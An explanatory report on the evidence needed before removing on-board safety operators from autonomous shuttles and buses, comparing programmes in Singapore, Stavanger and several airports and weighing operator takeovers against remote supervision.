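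Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. A fall from 40 near misses to 20 over the same distance is strong evidence that something changed, while a fall from four to two could easily be luck. But a near miss is counted only if somebody notices and reports it. The ratio of near misses to injuries can also change, so a company can't predict injuries by dividing the number of near misses by a fixed number.

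Closed-track tests can include dangers that may never arise during a road trial. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines a "Driver Licensing Test" of pass-or-fail scenarios with a "Driving Intelligence Test" for finding safety-critical situations. The researchers ran physical tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. But a fixed set of scenarios becomes less informative with use. Koopman and colleagues point out that passing shows only that a system is free of the bugs the tests can find.

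Simulation can vary one incident hundreds of times, but it relies on engineers' assumptions about sensors and other people. Road driving shows where those assumptions are wrong. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* therefore treats simulation, closed-course testing and public-road testing as necessary parts of one process. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) also calls for engineering rigour and a transparent safety culture. These are harder to measure, but whether people replay a takeover honestly or report a missed hazard depends on them.

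Passengers' opinions can't supply the missing evidence of safety. In LTA's survey of 2,330 passengers, 98% said they felt safe, according to The Straits Times. Feeling safe matters for a public service, but passengers can't judge how the shuttle would handle a rare failure or whether the operator would catch it.

### Conditions for removing the on-board operator

Several programmes have moved towards remote supervision, on very different terms.

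| Programme | Where it runs | On board | Remote staff | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punggol shuttles | Public roads | Operator | Some operators have already qualified | LTA's assessments must come first |
| Singapore bus services 400 and 191 | Public roads | Operator at first | Planned | Six months of testing |
| Stavanger | Selected sections of a bus route | Nobody, once the approval applies | One person for several buses | About three years with a safety driver, then a conditional pilot |
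| Tallinn Airport | Between aircraft hangars | No operator | One supervisor per vehicle | Tests from 2023, commercial running from 2025 |
| Düsseldorf Airport | Public roads | Operator | Remote operators drive the shuttles | None; the operator stays |

Singapore publishes the most detailed sequence of checks. According to CNA's *From closed circuit to open road*, a developer taking the direct route to driverless running needs a year's record that covers driverless operation with at least five similar vehicles. The closed-circuit test includes manual takeovers, and the final on-road assessment has two stages. In the first, the operator sits in the driver's seat with full control while LTA examines how the vehicle drives and whether it signals for help when it should. In the second, LTA examines remote operation, and the operator on board may have only an emergency stop button.

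An operator with only a button can't steer into a divider, so $r$ probably falls. But the operator also can't steer away from an oncoming truck, so $q$ rises for some hazards. A good record from the earlier stage therefore only partly applies after the change of controls.

According to LTA, developers without such a record must pass a harder test, which includes simulation and on-road driving, and then accumulate "good records" for a fixed period. Its published outline doesn't give the length of that period, a minimum distance or the number of incidents allowed. Some flexibility is sensible, because a quiet loop and a city-centre route need different evidence. But without published thresholds, residents can't tell how close a Punggol shuttle is to running without an operator.

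The planned change on Singapore's two bus services is easier to check because it has a date. The Star's *Autonomous buses will soon be taking to the streets of Singapore* (2025) describes a move to remote supervision after six months of testing. LTA (2025) asked bidders for remote operations systems and awarded a contract for an initial three years. Six months is a reasonable minimum, but time alone can't show that the buses are ready. Six buses that each drove 100 km a day would cover about 110,000 km in that time, even less than the distance on which Singapore's record so far is based.

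In Stavanger, the Karsan bus ran on the same route for slightly over three years before the authorities agreed to drop the safety driver, according to Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026). Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed* explains that the approval covers only selected sections of the line, and Futurism's *Norway Approves Autonomous Buses for Public Roads* reported that the buses first had to pass a conditional pilot. This limit to particular sections is a strength, because the Gothenburg collision showed that how safely this model brakes depends on the street.

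Airports can remove the operator with less evidence because they control who drives there and how fast. *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle* (Borrás, 2026) describes two shuttles running on airport grounds without a human monitor on board. *Autonomous Shuttles Begin Driverless Airside Operations at Tallinn Airport* (AviationPros) reports that the shuttles there drive about 1,000 km a week with an "autonomy rate" of 99.9%. At that pace, driving 8.1 million km would take more than 150 years, so the decision to remove the operator can't have been based on distance statistics. The autonomy rate doesn't add much evidence either, because it doesn't show what would have happened in the other 0.1%.

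A shuttle pilot in Düsseldorf tested the remote link before relying on it. In July and August 2026, control-centre staff drove shuttles on public roads while a safety operator on board could take over at any time, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Rheinmetall and MIRA launch teleoperated shuttle pilot at Düsseldorf Airport* (2026). This takes more staff time than running an ordinary bus, but the safety operator can still brake if the connection fails.

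### The case for and against removing the operator

The main argument for removing the operator from the vehicle is economic, since a service with an operator on every vehicle can't relieve a driver shortage. *Autonomous bus without safety driver hits road in Norway* (electrive, 2026) lists lower costs and new routes among the hoped-for benefits of having one person oversee several vehicles.

There is also a safety argument, since without an operator nobody can make a needless takeover. The rate of harm without an operator is simply $\lambda$. The operator reduces harm as long as $\lambda q + \mu r < \lambda$, or

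$$\lambda(1-q) > \mu r.$$

In the late stage of the example, the operator prevents seven collisions per million km and causes 0.05. Although this operator is fairly inattentive, removing them would more than triple the collision rate, from about 3 to 10 per million km. Removing them would reduce collisions only if the vehicle alone had fewer than about 0.07 per million km, or one every 14 million km.

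A higher $\mu r$ could change the balance. If Punggol's single collision reflected the true rate, operators there would cause about 5 minor collisions per million km and would need to prevent more than that to be worth having. LTA has published one finding that a takeover led to a collision and none that a takeover prevented one. This is weak evidence against operators, because a takeover that prevents a collision looks like ordinary driving and rarely makes the news. LTA could settle whether operators prevent more collisions than they cause by publishing reviews of takeovers in which nothing went wrong.

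A remote supervisor is a poor substitute for an on-board operator who can take over. Someone watching five vehicles can give each at most a fifth of their attention, so when a silent fault leaves only a second or two to react, they will be looking at another vehicle at least four times in five. Network delay shortens the time to react further. *AV Safety with a Telepresent Driver or Remote Safety Operator*, a 2022 post on Koopman's blog, warns that making this arrangement safe "is no easy thing". A network failure can also affect every vehicle at once, whereas an on-board operator who falls asleep affects only one.

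For these reasons, a vehicle supervised this way has to detect its own problems and stop safely, and the remote person mostly responds to its requests. BSI set a suitable standard in 2020, requiring a remotely monitored vehicle to be at least as safe as the same vehicle driven manually by an alert, competent person. The company could meet this with a capable remote operator or a vehicle that reliably reached a safe stop without help.

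The current edition, BSI's *PAS 1881:2026 Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), applies only where somebody inside the vehicle monitors it continuously and can intervene immediately. A British company that follows it therefore needs a new argument in its safety case if it removes the operator, because the system is then a different one.

Without an operator on board, passengers also lose someone who can help a wheelchair user, calm an argument or get everyone off a smoking bus. The European Commission notes that such a service would need automated systems on board to meet passengers' safety requirements, as well as comprehensive remote monitoring. Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver* describes remote passenger assistance in the Stavanger system, which can provide spoken but not physical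 help.

Koopman (2024) argues that acceptable safety depends not only on a low average rate of harm but also on who bears the risk, whether the vehicle drives negligently and whether it obeys the law. A shuttle that injured fewer people overall but more pedestrians would shift risk onto people who never chose to ride in it. A shuttle that kept stopping in yellow boxes would be breaking traffic rules even if it rarely hurt anyone.

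A company can best measure $\lambda$ while operators are still on board, because their takeovers reveal failures before anyone gets hurt. Once the operators leave, many of the same failures will cause collisions. The company could keep operators on a few vehicles and run each software update on those vehicles first.
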